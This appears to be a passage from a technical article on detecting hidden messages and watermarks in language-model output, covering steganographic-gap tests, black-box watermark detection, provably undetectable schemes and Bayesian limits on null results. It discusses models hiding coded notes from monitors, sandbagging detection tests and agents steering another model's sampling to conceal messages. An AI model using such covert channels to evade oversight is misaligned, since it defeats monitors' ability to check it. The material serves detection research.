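Aggressive rewriting also damaged the content. In a check of 100 summaries per code, another model judged that 16% of the aggressive paraphrases had lost or changed something important, compared with 3% of the mild ones. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount, and another changed 12 years to "a decade and a half".

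To see what such damage does by itself, the researchers paraphrased 2,000 summaries that had no code in them, as a negative control. A reader that had never learned a code was right about 69% of the time before the aggressive rewriting and 66% afterwards. Its accuracy on applications that should be refused fell further, from 67% to 59%, because the rewriting had obscured high expenses and other bad signs. A drop in performance after paraphrasing can therefore mean that the paraphraser destroyed a code or that it made the facts less clear, and summaries without a code are needed to tell the two apart.

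The experiment shows that researchers need to check that a paraphraser removes planted codes before they give much weight to a result of "no difference". It doesn't prove that Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong, because it tested only the paraphrasing step, on loan summaries, and did not repeat the training of two copies.

### Comparing two readers

The same study proposes a different measure, the steganographic gap. It compares a reader who knows the code with one of similar ability who doesn't. Each reader attempts a task with the text and without it, and the tester notes how much the text improves each one's score. The gap is the difference between the two improvements:

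$$\Delta = I_{\text{informed}} - I_{\text{uninformed}}$$

If the text helps both readers equally, nothing it conveys is hidden and the gap is zero. A positive gap means that the text contains information only the informed reader can use.

For the loan summaries, the informed reader was the model that had learned the code. The researchers trained the uninformed reader on 1,500 ordinary summaries. For the code that used numbered and dashed lists, the informed reader was right every time and the uninformed one 66% of the time, a gap of 34 percentage points. Across all six codes, the gaps ranged from 27 to 52 points. The two codes that paraphrasing had missed had gaps of 48 and 28 points.

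The design should produce a gap of about 30 points, since the finances alone allow about 70% accuracy. The two largest gaps need an explanation. With the headings code, the uninformed reader was right only 48% of the time, no better than chance. The coded summaries were longer and more hedged than the ones it had learned from, and it tended to approve every loan. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, which cut the gap from 52 points to about 35. The other 17 points or so had come from the unfamiliar prose.

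The same remedy didn't work for the sceptical memos, where the gap stayed at about 50. Those summaries cited missing credit histories and savings as problems, though the application form had no fields for them. The informed reader had learned to treat this criticism as a signal, while the uninformed reader took it seriously. The gap here therefore measures misleading content as well as a hidden message.

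The researchers also tried a code they expected anyone to be able to read. A model learned to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh applicants, who got the loans in this experiment, positively. The trained model and an untrained one both reached about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. This is a useful negative control because a test for unusual wording alone might well have flagged the summaries.

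### What the comparison needs when nobody knows the code

In the loan experiment, the researchers could train an informed reader because they had written the code. For a claimed channel, there may be no informed reader. If a model is suspected of leaving coded notes to itself in its reasoning, it can serve as its own informed reader, and the tester doesn't need to learn how the code works. But if somebody claims that a chatbot's replies carry messages to an unknown recipient, the tester has no such reader and can't calculate the gap. A fresh session of the same chatbot might serve as the reader, but only if the chatbot can also read any hidden messages it writes. A low score from that session would not rule out a code meant for somebody else.

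The tester also needs a question that the hidden content would help to answer, and must know the correct answers. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* shows what can happen when the question is wrong. The researchers scrambled the words in a model's reasoning with a simple cipher that swaps letters and leaves digits alone. When they asked both readers to solve the original maths problem, the gap between the readers was close to zero, because the numbers were still legible. When they asked whether the reasoning contained a remark about being evaluated, the gap grew steeply as they scrambled more words. If someone claims only that "there is a message", it is hard to know what to ask.

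The gap measures only information that the informed reader uses during the test, so it misses an instruction to act next month. A model that recognises the test could also do badly on purpose, which would shrink the gap. The researchers argue that this is hard to do well, because the model has to match the score of an uninformed reader it may know nothing about.

A gap can arise without any code if the uninformed reader is less able. The study suggests trying several uninformed readers of increasing ability to see whether the gap persists. But a very able one may work out the code by itself, which would be even more useful to a tester than a gap. In a coin-tossing task where "Sun" stood for heads and "Moon" for tails, the gap shrank as the uninformed model got more time to think, and the researchers confirmed that it was working out what the code words meant more often.

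Despite these demands, the method has an advantage over Fleshman's detectors. It measures what the text enables a reader to do, so in principle it can reveal a channel that leaves no statistical trace in the text.

### Looking for a watermark without the key

A watermark is a planted signal that an outsider may want to find without the key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* presented three tests for this in 2024, each for a different family of watermarks. The tester only needs to be able to send the model questions.

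For green-list watermarks, the tester gives the model a phrase such as "I bought" followed by a repeated digit and asks it to complete the phrase with a random choice from four kinds of fruit. The tester collects 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations of ten verbs and nine digits. The green list depends only on the last few tokens, which are all the same digit, so a watermark makes a given digit shift the choice in the same direction whatever the verb, even though the model may prefer different fruits after different verbs. To check whether the pattern could be luck, a program shuffles the 90 results 10,000 times and counts how often a shuffled table looks as regular as the real one.

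For watermarks that read their random numbers from one long secret list, like that of Kuditipudi and colleagues, the tester sends a single prompt 1,000 times and counts the different replies. An unmarked model asked for a story should give 1,000 different openings. If the list has k starting places, the expected number is

$$k\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{1000}\right)$$

That comes to about 251 for a list of 256 and about 791 for a list of 2,048.

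Some watermarks keep a cache of recent word sequences and switch off when a sequence repeats. To detect one, the tester asks the model to pick between two fruits 75 times with the same sequence in the cache and 75 times after clearing the cache. If the share of picks for each fruit differs between the two sets, the tester has seen the model's behaviour both with and without the watermark.

The researchers ran all three tests on seven open models, with no watermark and with watermarks of various types and strengths. The reply-counting test caught its target every time. The green-list test did well on most models. On the six models other than Yi1.5-9B, whose published detection rates contradict each other, it caught the watermark in at least 94% of runs for 43 of 48 combinations of model and setting. It failed completely in two of the other five, both on Qwen2-7B. One of those two watermarks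 used δ = 4, and neither was especially faint.

The paper's main results are median p-values for each setting, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong if there were no watermark. A median below 0.05 shows only that the test detected the watermark in more than half of the runs. For one green-list setting on Llama2-13B, the median was 0.014, but the test detected the watermark in only 54% of runs. The cache test's detection rates on the same model were as low as 56%. A tester who runs such a test once on a contested model therefore needs the detection rate rather than the median.

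Weakening the planted watermark showed when the reply-counting test fails. The researchers randomly switched off the watermark for a small share of tokens. With a list of 2,048, the test still detected the watermark when 1% or 2% of tokens were unmarked, but not at 5%, where the p-value was 0.65. A repeated reply can stand out only if the unmarked tokens haven't changed either copy, and at 5% only about one in 13 of the 50-token replies would contain no unmarked tokens.

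### GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini

The researchers then ran the tests on three commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. None of the nine results was significant, with p-values from 0.135 to 0.998. They say they can't conclude from this whether the models had watermarks.

The validation suggests that a list watermark with up to 2,048 starting places would very probably have shown up in the commercial models, if they behaved like the open ones. A green-list watermark would probably have shown up too, though the failures on Qwen2-7B show that the test can fail because of the model itself. Nobody could plant a watermark in GPT-4 to check. Claude 3's answers varied so little that the researchers had to lengthen them from 50 to 75 tokens. For the cache test, they had to guess that the provider kept one record for all users and cleared it every 1,000 seconds.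 If the provider did otherwise, the test might have compared marked answers with other marked answers.

The companies' later disclosures don't contradict these null results. Google and Anthropic started watermarking text only after the first version of the paper was complete, and it is still unclear whether OpenAI does.

Still, the Gemini result would have been weak evidence about SynthID-Text even if Google had already been using it. In the green-list test, the digit normally has to be repeated at least as many times as the number of previous tokens the watermark uses, so overestimating that number is safe. For SynthID-Text, the researchers found that the two numbers must match exactly. They detected SynthID-Text on an open model after making this adjustment, and they suggest first estimating the number of tokens with a separate series of queries.

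The researchers did not test the watermarked Gemini website, because someone would have had to enter thousands of prompts by hand. Their tests had therefore found watermarks only in models they had marked themselves. Anthropic's watermark also covers text from its API, where a program can send the prompts, so a tester could now use it as a positive control on a commercial service.

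## When does a planted channel fail to stand in for the claimed one?

A test that detects Anthropic's watermark in Claude's replies may miss another code in the same replies. The tester knows how a planted channel works, but the claimed channel may work differently. If it does, high power to detect the planted channel is no reason to expect high power to detect the claimed one.

A difference in strength between the planted and claimed channels causes the least trouble. If a test detects a green-list watermark that makes 55% of tokens green, it should do at least as well at 60%, so planting a channel weaker than the claimed one gives a cautious estimate of power. Different kinds of code can't be ranked this way. The detector that Dimgba and Williams built found every message hidden in invisible characters but, at the same threshold, one in 104 of those hidden in synonyms.

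In *Subsequent embedding in targeted image steganalysis*, Megías and Lerch-Hostalot list several ways a detector's training samples can differ from the images it later judges. The images may come from a different source, the sender may use a different hiding method or an unknown message length, and the collection may mix several methods and settings.

### A smaller message in the same kind of picture

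Wu, Zhong and Liu (2017), in *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for Image Steganalysis with Shared Normalization*, measured how changing only the message length affects detection. For each of five message sizes, they trained a neural network to distinguish photographs from copies in which a program called S-UNIWARD had hidden data. They then tested each network on all five sizes. The table shows three of the sizes, in bits per pixel. The error is the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, so guessing gives 50%.

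| Trained on | Error at 0.05 | Error at 0.2 | Error at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 bits per pixel | 42.1% | 31.4% | 26.6% |
| 0.2 bits per pixel | 44.2% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 bits per pixel | 47.5% | 30.0% | 16.5% |

The network trained on the largest messages had an error of 16.5% on messages of that size and 47.5% on the smallest. Most of the increase occurred because small messages are fainter, since even the network trained on them had an error of 42.1%. Training on the wrong size added only about five points of error, but it removed two-thirds of the remaining difference between power and the false-positive rate. That difference, which equals one minus twice the error, was 67 percentage points for the largest messages, 16 for the smallest with the right training, and 5 for the smallest with the wrong training.

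The length of a message affects where it is hidden as well as how much of the image changes. S-UNIWARD hides data where changes are hardest to notice. In an example photograph, the smallest message occupied only sharp edges and textured patches, while the largest spread over nearly all of a building. This may be why the network trained on the smallest messages also did poorly on the largest, with an error of 26.6% instead of 16.5%. Error rose only slightly between neighbouring sizes. The network trained at size 0.4 had an error of 21.5% at 0.3, compared with 20.7% for the network trained at 0.3. A tester who plants messages at closely spaced sizes can therefore estimate the test's power at the sizes in between.

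Even the shortest messages in this experiment were long. At 0.05 bits per pixel, the message in a 512 by 512 pixel photograph is about 13,000 bits, or 1,600 letters at eight bits each, which is about 400 times as long as a hidden "HELP".

*Steganalyzer performances in operational contexts* (2016) argues that researchers always evaluated detectors on a large payload whose size the detector's designer knew, which made the contest "totally unfair". Its experiments achieved an acceptable separation between marked and unmarked pictures for only one of three hiding methods, and only after training on large messages.

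Changing the hiding method can also make a detector much less accurate. Wu and colleagues tested their network, trained on S-UNIWARD, on three other methods at the same message size. Its error rose significantly for two of them, HUGO-BD and HILL, which make their changes in different parts of the picture.

A real sender may also use a detector to choose where to hide data. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) studies a sender who spreads one message over many pictures, favoring those where hiding data barely changes the detector's score. Earlier work had found that, when the tester used the same detector, the payload such a sender could hide at constant risk grew roughly as the number of pictures to the power 0.85, so 16 times as many pictures could hold about 10.6 times as much data. A tester who plants messages in randomly chosen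 pictures will overestimate the test's power against this sender. The sender generally does worse when the tester uses a different detector, even an inferior one, so a tester has reason to keep the choice of detector private.

### Subject, editing and the key

A text's subject matters because predictable passages, such as computer code, leave little room for a hidden message. If the claim concerns replies about programming, the tester needs to plant hidden messages in replies about programming that have similar prompts and lengths.

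The planted replies also need the same handling as the contested ones. Suppose someone cropped screenshots of the contested replies and retyped the text before the tester received it. Retyping would remove invisible characters and might change punctuation or spelling, so the tester should put the planted replies through the same steps. If nobody knows how the contested text was handled, the tester can measure the test's power under light and heavy editing and use the lower figure. Deliberately paraphrased plants should be tested in a separate batch.

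A tester who plants a watermark has its key, but nobody testing a claimed code has the key to that code. A keyed detector that catches 99% of the marked replies shows that the marks are there. To learn whether the planned test works, the tester has to run it on the marked replies without the key. That test may have far less power than the keyed detector, and for some watermarks it will be no better than guessing.

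### Cachin's measure

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the search for a hidden message as a choice between two hypotheses, one in which the text comes from the ordinary source and one in which it comes from a source that hides messages. He measured security by the relative entropy, or divergence, between the two sources:

$$D = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

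Q(x) is the probability that the ordinary source produces the text x, and P(x) is the probability that the message-hiding source does. With the natural logarithm, D is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. D is zero when each text has the same probability under both sources, which Cachin called perfect security, and it grows as those probabilities differ more.

For example, suppose a tester who has the key sees a text of one token. The token is green half the time if unmarked and 60% of the time if marked. Then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.091 + 0.112, or about 0.02.

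D limits the power of every possible test. Call the false-positive rate α and the power β. The limit follows in three steps:

1. A test flags some texts and clears the rest. An ordinary text lands among the flagged ones with probability α, and a marked text does so with probability β.
2. Sorting texts into two piles can hide differences between the sources but can't create any. The divergence between the piles is therefore no larger than D:

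$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}\;\le\; D$$

3. The left side is at least 2(β − α)². Both quantities are zero when β = α. As β rises above α, the left side grows at the rate (β − α)/(β(1 − β)), while 2(β − α)² grows at the rate 4(β − α). Since β(1 − β) is never more than 1/4, the left side grows at least as fast.

So 2(β − α)² cannot exceed D, which gives

$$\beta \le \alpha + \sqrt{D/2}$$

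This is a form of Pinsker's inequality. With D = 0.02, the square root of D/2 is 0.1, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate has a power of at most 15%. This limit applies to any statistic or neural network tested on a single text. Solving the inequality in step 2 directly gives a tighter maximum of 10.6%.

Planted samples can put a lower limit on D. On the largest messages, Wu and colleagues' detector had a power 67 percentage points above its false-positive rate, so D must have been at least 2 × 0.67², or about 0.9 nats per picture. A failed test doesn't put an upper limit on D, because D may be large and the detector may be measuring the wrong features, such as word counts when the code is in the punctuation.

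### How the evidence adds up

The log-probability of a set of independent texts is the sum of their separate log-probabilities, so the divergence for n independent texts of the same kind is nD. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) uses this rule in its account of Cachin's definition. The table shows the results for texts with D = 0.02 each and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Texts | Total D | Maximum power, simple formula | Maximum power, from step 2 |
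|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 15% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 37% | 30% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 55% | 50% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 76% | 71% |
| 100 | 2.0 | no limit | 90% |

Reaching 95% power takes a total D of at least 2.65, or 133 such texts. A real test may need more. The green-list count needs about 265 tokens when 60% are green, even though each token has almost the same D as one of these texts. If D is exactly zero, the power stays at the false-positive rate no matter how many texts are tested.

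The sum holds only for independent texts, and reusing a key can make texts dependent. To a tester without the key, a single reply under Aaronson's watermark has the same distribution as an unmarked reply, so its D is zero. But the same key and prompt always produce the same reply, so a tester who receives the same long story twice can detect the watermark.

Perfect security also limits the length of the message. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* shows that, under Cachin's definition, the hidden information can't exceed the entropy of the source. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes schemes that approach this limit for sources with a finite memory. A 200-token reply with an average entropy of half a bit per token can hold at most about 100 perfectly hidden bits, enough for 12 letters at eight bits each or perhaps a few dozen with good compression. Such a reply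 can't perfectly hide a page of text, whatever the tests find.

### Messages that no efficient test can find

A sender may not need D to be zero if the tester has limited computing time, the case Hopper, Langford and von Ahn considered in *Provably Secure Steganography*. In the definition that grew out of their work, the tester may choose the messages to hide, then receives either texts that carry them or ordinary texts, and has to say which. The scheme is secure if no efficient program beats guessing by more than a negligible amount.

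In a simple example, the sender and receiver share a key and a function that turns the key and any text into a 0 or a 1. To send a 1, the sender asks a language model for replies until the function returns a 1, which takes two tries on average, and posts that reply. The receiver applies the function to the reply and reads the bit. To anyone without the key, the function's output looks like a coin toss, so the post seems like an ordinary reply.

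Hopper and his colleagues proved that secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which a computer can calculate easily but can't practically reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

An outsider with unlimited time could still try every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years. Mächtle and colleagues could search for hidden seeds because a 32-bit seed has only 4.3 billion possible values. So D may be large enough to allow high power in principle even when every test anyone can run fails.

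Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir applied this idea to watermarks in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Their scheme avoids the repeated bias that makes watermarks based on the last few tokens detectable. The program draws tokens at random as usual until the reply's opening is so unusual that it will almost certainly never recur. It then feeds that opening and the key into a pseudorandom function, whose outputs determine the remaining tokens.

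To anyone without the key, those outputs look like fresh random numbers in every reply, even if they send the model many prompts of their choosing. The key holder tries each point where the opening could have ended, recomputes the numbers that would have followed, and checks whether the tokens fit them better than they would by chance. The guarantee again assumes that one-way functions exist, and detection still needs a reply with enough entropy.

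This watermark carries no message, but *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* adds a payload with error-correcting codes. It points out that a provider could hide the user's name, the time or the prompt in a chatbot's replies, and that even a model running offline could leak internal information to someone who later sees its output.

### What working programs give away

A security proof applies to a program only if the program does what the proof assumes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares six text-hiding methods from the literature on provable security. Two of them, ADG and Meteor, change the model's probabilities at individual steps. D is therefore not exactly zero, and the two methods don't have Cachin's perfect security, though a tester can't necessarily detect the change.

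Other leaks come from the software around a scheme. For example, rounding can distort how often rare tokens appear, and a cache can switch a watermark off when a word sequence repeats.

A model's probabilities also vary slightly from one computer to another. When Fleshman ran the same models on two types of graphics processor, the next-token probabilities differed on average by about 1% in total variation, which is the largest possible gap between a test's power and its false-positive rate. A test that saw only one token could therefore tell the two processors apart with power about one percentage point above its false-positive rate.

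This tiny difference broke older hiding schemes, which need the receiver to reproduce the sender's probabilities exactly. With Discop, one of the methods that Yan and colleagues list as leaving the model's probabilities unchanged, the receiver decoded every message when using the same type of processor as the sender, but none when using the other type. Running both sides in 64-bit arithmetic fixed the problem for arithmetic coding on the processors tested, but few people run language models that way, so the precision can reveal the sender over many comments. Fleshman's scheme tolerates such mismatches, and the receiver decoded every test message even with a model from a different family, so a sender no longer has to risk detection this way to make decoding reliable.

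The proofs also compare marked text only with unmarked text from the same model in the same configuration, so they don't guarantee that nobody will notice anything unusual. If a sender posts machine-written comments where people normally write their own, a tester may recognise the model's style. The tester then knows that a model wrote the comments, but still can't tell whether they carry a message.

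### A varied set of plants

A tester can answer much of the original objection by planting several different kinds of channel. Yan and colleagues count 148 ways of hiding messages in text, far too many to try, but they group them into families. Some methods change the spacing or layout of an existing text, replace its words or rewrite its sentences, while others make a language model generate new text around the message. For a claim that a chatbot's replies contain a code, a reasonable set might look like this:

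| Plant | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Whether the test examines the raw text or only the visible words |
| Sentence initials that spell a random string | Whether it can find a code in the position of letters |
| A few synonym swaps per reply | Whether it can find very small payloads |
| Watermark with 60%, 55% and 52% green tokens | Where its power begins to fall |
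| The same watermarks after editing | How much signal survives handling |
| Undetectable watermark | Whether it flags replies for some unrelated reason |

Plants near the detection limit are particularly good at exposing faults. Suppose a formatting step accidentally halves the watermark's signal in 400-token replies. A strong plant drops from 70% green tokens to 60%, and a keyed count still detects about 99% of the replies. A weaker plant drops from 60% to 55%, and its detection rate falls from 99% to 64%. A tester who used only the strong plant could easily miss the fault.

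The undetectable watermark belongs in the set because the test should miss it. With a 5% false-positive rate, the test should flag about 10 of 200 replies carrying this watermark. If it flags 25, nearly five standard deviations above that, it is probably detecting something other than the hidden signal. The planted replies may be longer than the unmarked ones, or come from another version of the model. The same fault may have inflated the test's measured power on the other planted signals.

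The tester should also keep one kind of plant out of the test's development. *Steganalyzer performances in operational contexts* trained an image detector on 500 pictures from each of two hiding programs, then tried it on 1,000 from a third. For text, a colleague can choose the held-out code and reveal it only after the tester has settled the method and thresholds. The result gives some idea of how the test performs on a code its designer did not expect, though it is weak evidence of how the test would perform on another.

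The tester then reports the test's power separately for each kind of planted channel and limits the conclusion to those kinds. After a null result, for example, the tester might rule out sentence-initial codes of at least eight letters and word biases above a stated strength, but not every possible hidden message.

After a null result, a believer can always reply that the real code is of a different kind from the planted one. The tester can reduce this problem by first asking the believer where the code is, how often it appears and who is supposed to read it, and then planting codes that match the answers. If the believer changes the answers after the test, the new description is a new claim and needs its own plants.

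### Who could use a provably hidden channel?

In principle, a provably hidden message could evade every test, even tests that detect every planted channel, but somebody has to be able to send and read it. In Fleshman's setting, the sender and receiver agree beforehand on a secret key, a message length and a rule for building the prompts. The sender also runs the model and controls how it draws each word.

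Researchers have relaxed some of these requirements. Von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography* describes schemes for people who have never met or exchanged a secret. The security of these schemes rests on computational assumptions. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* describes a method that needs no shared secret for sources with a finite memory. But anyone who knows the method can extract the same bits as the receiver, so those bits must look random, which usually means encrypting the message first.

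Access to the model is also becoming less of an obstacle. Pang and Bai's scheme, in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, needs only an online service that accepts a seed, whereas many earlier schemes needed the model's full probabilities. The simple scheme in which the sender keeps requesting replies needs even less access, since the sender only has to choose which reply to post, though someone must still make that choice with the message in mind.

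A provably hidden channel looks like ordinary output to everyone without the key. A pattern that a person without the key notices while reading a chatbot's replies must therefore come from a weaker code, a habit of the model or chance. If tests find nothing and the person then says the code must be undetectable, they contradict their own report of having noticed it.

A chatbot would probably also struggle to use such a channel by itself in an ordinary conversation, because the model supplies only the probabilities and separate software draws the words. To hide a message with this kind of security, the model would have to carry out a cryptographic calculation while writing and adjust its own probabilities to fit the result, and a receiver would need the matching key. An agent that can run programs has an easier route, because it could run another model and control that model's sampling. In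 that case, the record of the programs it ran would be a better place to look than its prose.

A hidden channel is much more plausible when the accused sender is the company that runs the chatbot. The company controls the sampling, can keep the key to itself and may be both sender and receiver, so it needs no secret agreement with anyone. If somebody claims that a provider hides user identities in its replies, outsiders can test the text to rule out careless versions of the scheme but not a well-made one. Checking for a well-made version would require access to the sampling software and its keys.

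## What does finding nothing say about an unverified claim?

Finding no code in a chatbot's replies should lower a tester's belief that one exists, by an amount that depends mainly on the test's power. For example, a tester might check 1,000 separate claims that a chatbot's replies carry a code, 100 of which are true, using a test with 40% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The test would catch 40 of the 100 real codes and miss 60. It would also raise 45 false alarms among the 900 false claims and correctly find nothing in the other 855. Of the 915 null results, 60, or 6.6%, would be missed codes. A null result therefore lowers the chance that a claim is true from 10% to 6.6%, a reduction of only about a third.

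If the power is 98%, the test misses two of the 100 real codes. It then gives 857 null results, each with a 0.2% chance of being a missed code.

The general rule is simplest in odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. A null result multiplies the odds by the chance of getting it if the code exists, divided by the chance of getting it if no code exists:

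$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-\text{power}}{1-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

This is Bayes' theorem for a test with two outcomes. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the fraction is 0.6/0.95, or 0.63, when the power is 40%, and 0.02/0.95, or 0.02, when the power is 98%. The table applies it to people who start with different beliefs, using the same false-positive rate.

| Belief before the test | Power 5% | Power 40% | Power 80% | Power 95% | Power 98% |
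|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.6% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 39% | 17% | 5% | 2% |

A believer and a sceptic will rarely agree on the starting belief, and no experiment with planted channels can settle it. They can agree on the fraction, because it depends only on the test. If the tester publishes the fraction, each reader can multiply their own starting belief by it.

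The false-positive rate has little effect on what a null result implies. With a starting belief of 10% and a power of 40%, lowering the rate from 5% to 1% changes the belief after a null result from 6.6% to 6.3%. The rate matters far more when the test flags something. A flag raises the same starting belief to 47% if the rate is 5%, and to 82% if it is 1%.

Uncertainty about the power matters most when the power is high, because the formula uses the miss rate, and a small error in the power is then large relative to the miss rate. A test that misses three of 60 planted samples has a measured power of 95%, but the tester can claim only 86% with confidence. A null result lowers a 10% belief in the claim to 0.6% if the power is 95%, but only to 1.6% if it is 86%.

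For synonym codes, Dimgba and Williams's detector has a fraction of exactly one at its strict threshold, so a pass should not change anyone's belief. At the looser threshold, a pass would lower a belief of 10% to about 5%, which is useful even though the detector's alarms can't be trusted there, because it also flagged a third of the unmarked replies.

Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence. If a test with 40% power finds nothing in six separate batches of replies, and a real code would have been in all six, the probability that the code exists falls from 10% to about 0.7%. This calculation multiplies the chances of a miss in each batch, which is valid only if each batch gives the test a new, independent chance to find the code. A test that looks only at words, for example, will miss a code in the punctuation in every batch.

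### When the test covers only some of the possibilities

*Hide and Seek* (Provos and Honeyman, 2003) retells the story of a Roman general who shaved a slave's head, tattooed a message on it and let the hair grow back. Guards who know the trick can shave everyone who passes. If they find no tattoo on a traveller's scalp, they have excellent evidence that he carries no message there, but they still don't know whether he has a letter sewn into his coat.

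Most claims of hidden messages leave open whether the test could detect the alleged channel. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and divides that chance equally between channels that the test detects with 95% power and channels that it cannot detect at all. In 10,000 such cases, 500 have a detectable channel, 500 have an undetectable one and 9,000 have none.

| | Cases | Null results |
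|---|---|---|
| Covered channel | 500 | 25 |
| Undetectable channel | 500 | 475 |
| No channel | 9,000 | 8,550 |

The test still flags 5% of the undetectable channels by chance, the same rate at which it flags unmarked text. Of the 9,050 null results, 500 are for texts that contain a channel. A null result therefore lowers the probability of the claim only from 10% to 5.5%, even though the tester can truthfully report 95% power.

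Making the test more sensitive to the channels it already covers would hardly help. The belief would still be 5.3% if the test caught every one of them, or if it were repeated a hundred times. Wider coverage would help much more. A test with 95% power over nine-tenths of the possibilities, instead of half, would lower the belief to 1.6%. A tester with a limited budget may therefore learn more by adding a new kind of plant than by collecting more text.

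After a null result, a claimant may retreat to the undetectable version of the claim. With the same figures, that version had a 5% chance before the test and has 5.2% afterwards. It rises slightly because the test ruled out some of the alternatives, but it doesn't gain the full 5% that the detectable version had. Dividing the 10% equally between the two versions is also generous to many claimants. Someone who says they noticed a code while reading has described a channel that people can detect without a key, so most of the 10% should go to the detectable version from the start.

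### How many messages can a search miss?

So far the question has been whether a code exists. In a large collection, a more useful question is how many messages could be there. Suppose k of the items carry a message, and the whole search has a power p of finding each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding none is

$$(1-p)^k \approx e^{-pk}$$

The chance that a search with power p misses all k messages is roughly e⁻ᵖᵏ, which falls to 5% when pk is about 3. So a search that finds nothing is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 3/p messages. This is the rule of three again, applied to messages the search might have missed instead of plants it caught. The shortcut is accurate for weak searches but overestimates the limit for strong ones. At a power of 10% it gives 30 messages, when the exact answer is 28. At 40% it gives seven or eight, when the exact answer is five.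 At 98%, the search would almost certainly have found even a single message.

The formula doesn't include the size of the collection, so a search with 10% power could miss 30 messages among a thousand pictures or among two million. But searching more pictures lowers the share that could carry messages, from 3% in the small collection to one in 67,000 in the large one. The lower share matters for a claim that hidden messages are common, but not for a claim that one small group has been using them.

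### Two million pictures from eBay

The search for terrorists' messages on eBay allows both calculations. Provos and Honeyman point out that the *USA Today* report behind the rumours, from February 2001, gave no technical information that a reader could use to check it. They therefore had to choose the channels themselves, and picked JSteg, JPHide and OutGuess, which anybody could download. Their crawler saved only JPEG files between 20 and 400 kilobytes, so the search did not cover smaller or larger ones.

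The image scan, which had detected between 40% and 85% of the planted JPHide messages, flagged about 17,000 of the two million pictures. Of these, 15,000 appeared to contain JPHide messages.

These flags were almost worthless as evidence of hidden messages. If the collection held 30 real JPHide messages and the scan caught 40% of them, only 12 of the 15,000 flagged pictures would contain one, or one in 1,250. Provos and Honeyman call this the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of trusting an alarm without considering how rare the thing it detects is. They needed a check that would almost never be wrong.

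The check was a password attack. JPHide encrypts each message with the user's password and writes a header into the picture, part of which also depends on the password. The program Stegbreak takes a word from a dictionary, works out what the header would be if that word were the password, and compares the result with the picture. For the older version of JPHide, 40 bits have to match, and a wrong word matches them about once in a trillion tries. Provos and Honeyman mention a dictionary of about 577,000 words in a test run. With that dictionary, an attack on all 15,000 pictures would make about 8.7 billion guesses and have less than a 1% chance of producing a false match. A match would therefore have been strong evidence of a hidden message. Sixty computers ran the attack on all 15,000 pictures and found no genuine message.

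### Multiplying the powers

A message counted as a find only if the scan flagged it and the password attack opened it. The power of the whole search is therefore the scan's power multiplied by the share of flagged messages that the attack could open.

The tracer images in the password attack may not supply the second number, because Provos and Honeyman do not explain how they chose the tracers' passwords. If they took the passwords from the dictionary, opening the tracers showed that the computers were working, but not how often the attack would open a stranger's picture.

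The best substitute is Daniel Klein's study, which they cited and which found that nearly 25% of passwords could be guessed. If the same were true of people who hide messages in pictures, the overall power against JPHide in the worst case would be 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. About 3/0.10 = 30 messages could have escaped. With 30 messages in the collection, the scan would have flagged 12 on average and the attack would have opened three of those, so finding none would have been unlucky but possible.

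| Program | Scan | Password attack | Whole search | Messages that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPHide, best case | 85% | 25% (assumed) | 21% | about 14 |
| JPHide, worst case | 40% | 25% (assumed) | 10% | about 30 |
| OutGuess 0.13b | 40% | close to zero | close to zero | about 5,000 |
| OutGuess 0.2 | no better than chance | not applicable | zero | no limit |

The password attack is no use for the third row, because Stegbreak couldn't distinguish the right OutGuess password from many wrong ones. Only the scan limits how many messages there could have been. It flagged about 0.1% of the two million pictures, or 2,000, as OutGuess 0.13b. If all those flags were correct and the scan missed 60% of the messages, there would have been about 5,000 in total. The search can't rule out that many, though nobody has reason to believe they existed.

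JSteg could have given the strongest null result. Plain JSteg doesn't encrypt, and its Windows version used keys so short that one computer could try every key within four days. The scan flagged only about 60 pictures as JSteg. If Provos and Honeyman had tried every key on all of them, the overall power would have been close to the scan's 98%, and they could have ruled out even one JSteg message in the collection. They reported completing the attack only for the JPHide pictures.

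The 25% is the weakest figure in the calculation. Klein studied computer passwords in general, and people who hide messages from intelligence agencies probably choose passwords that are harder to guess. If only 10% of them chose a guessable password, 75 messages could remain in the worst JPHide case, and if only 1% did, 750 could remain.

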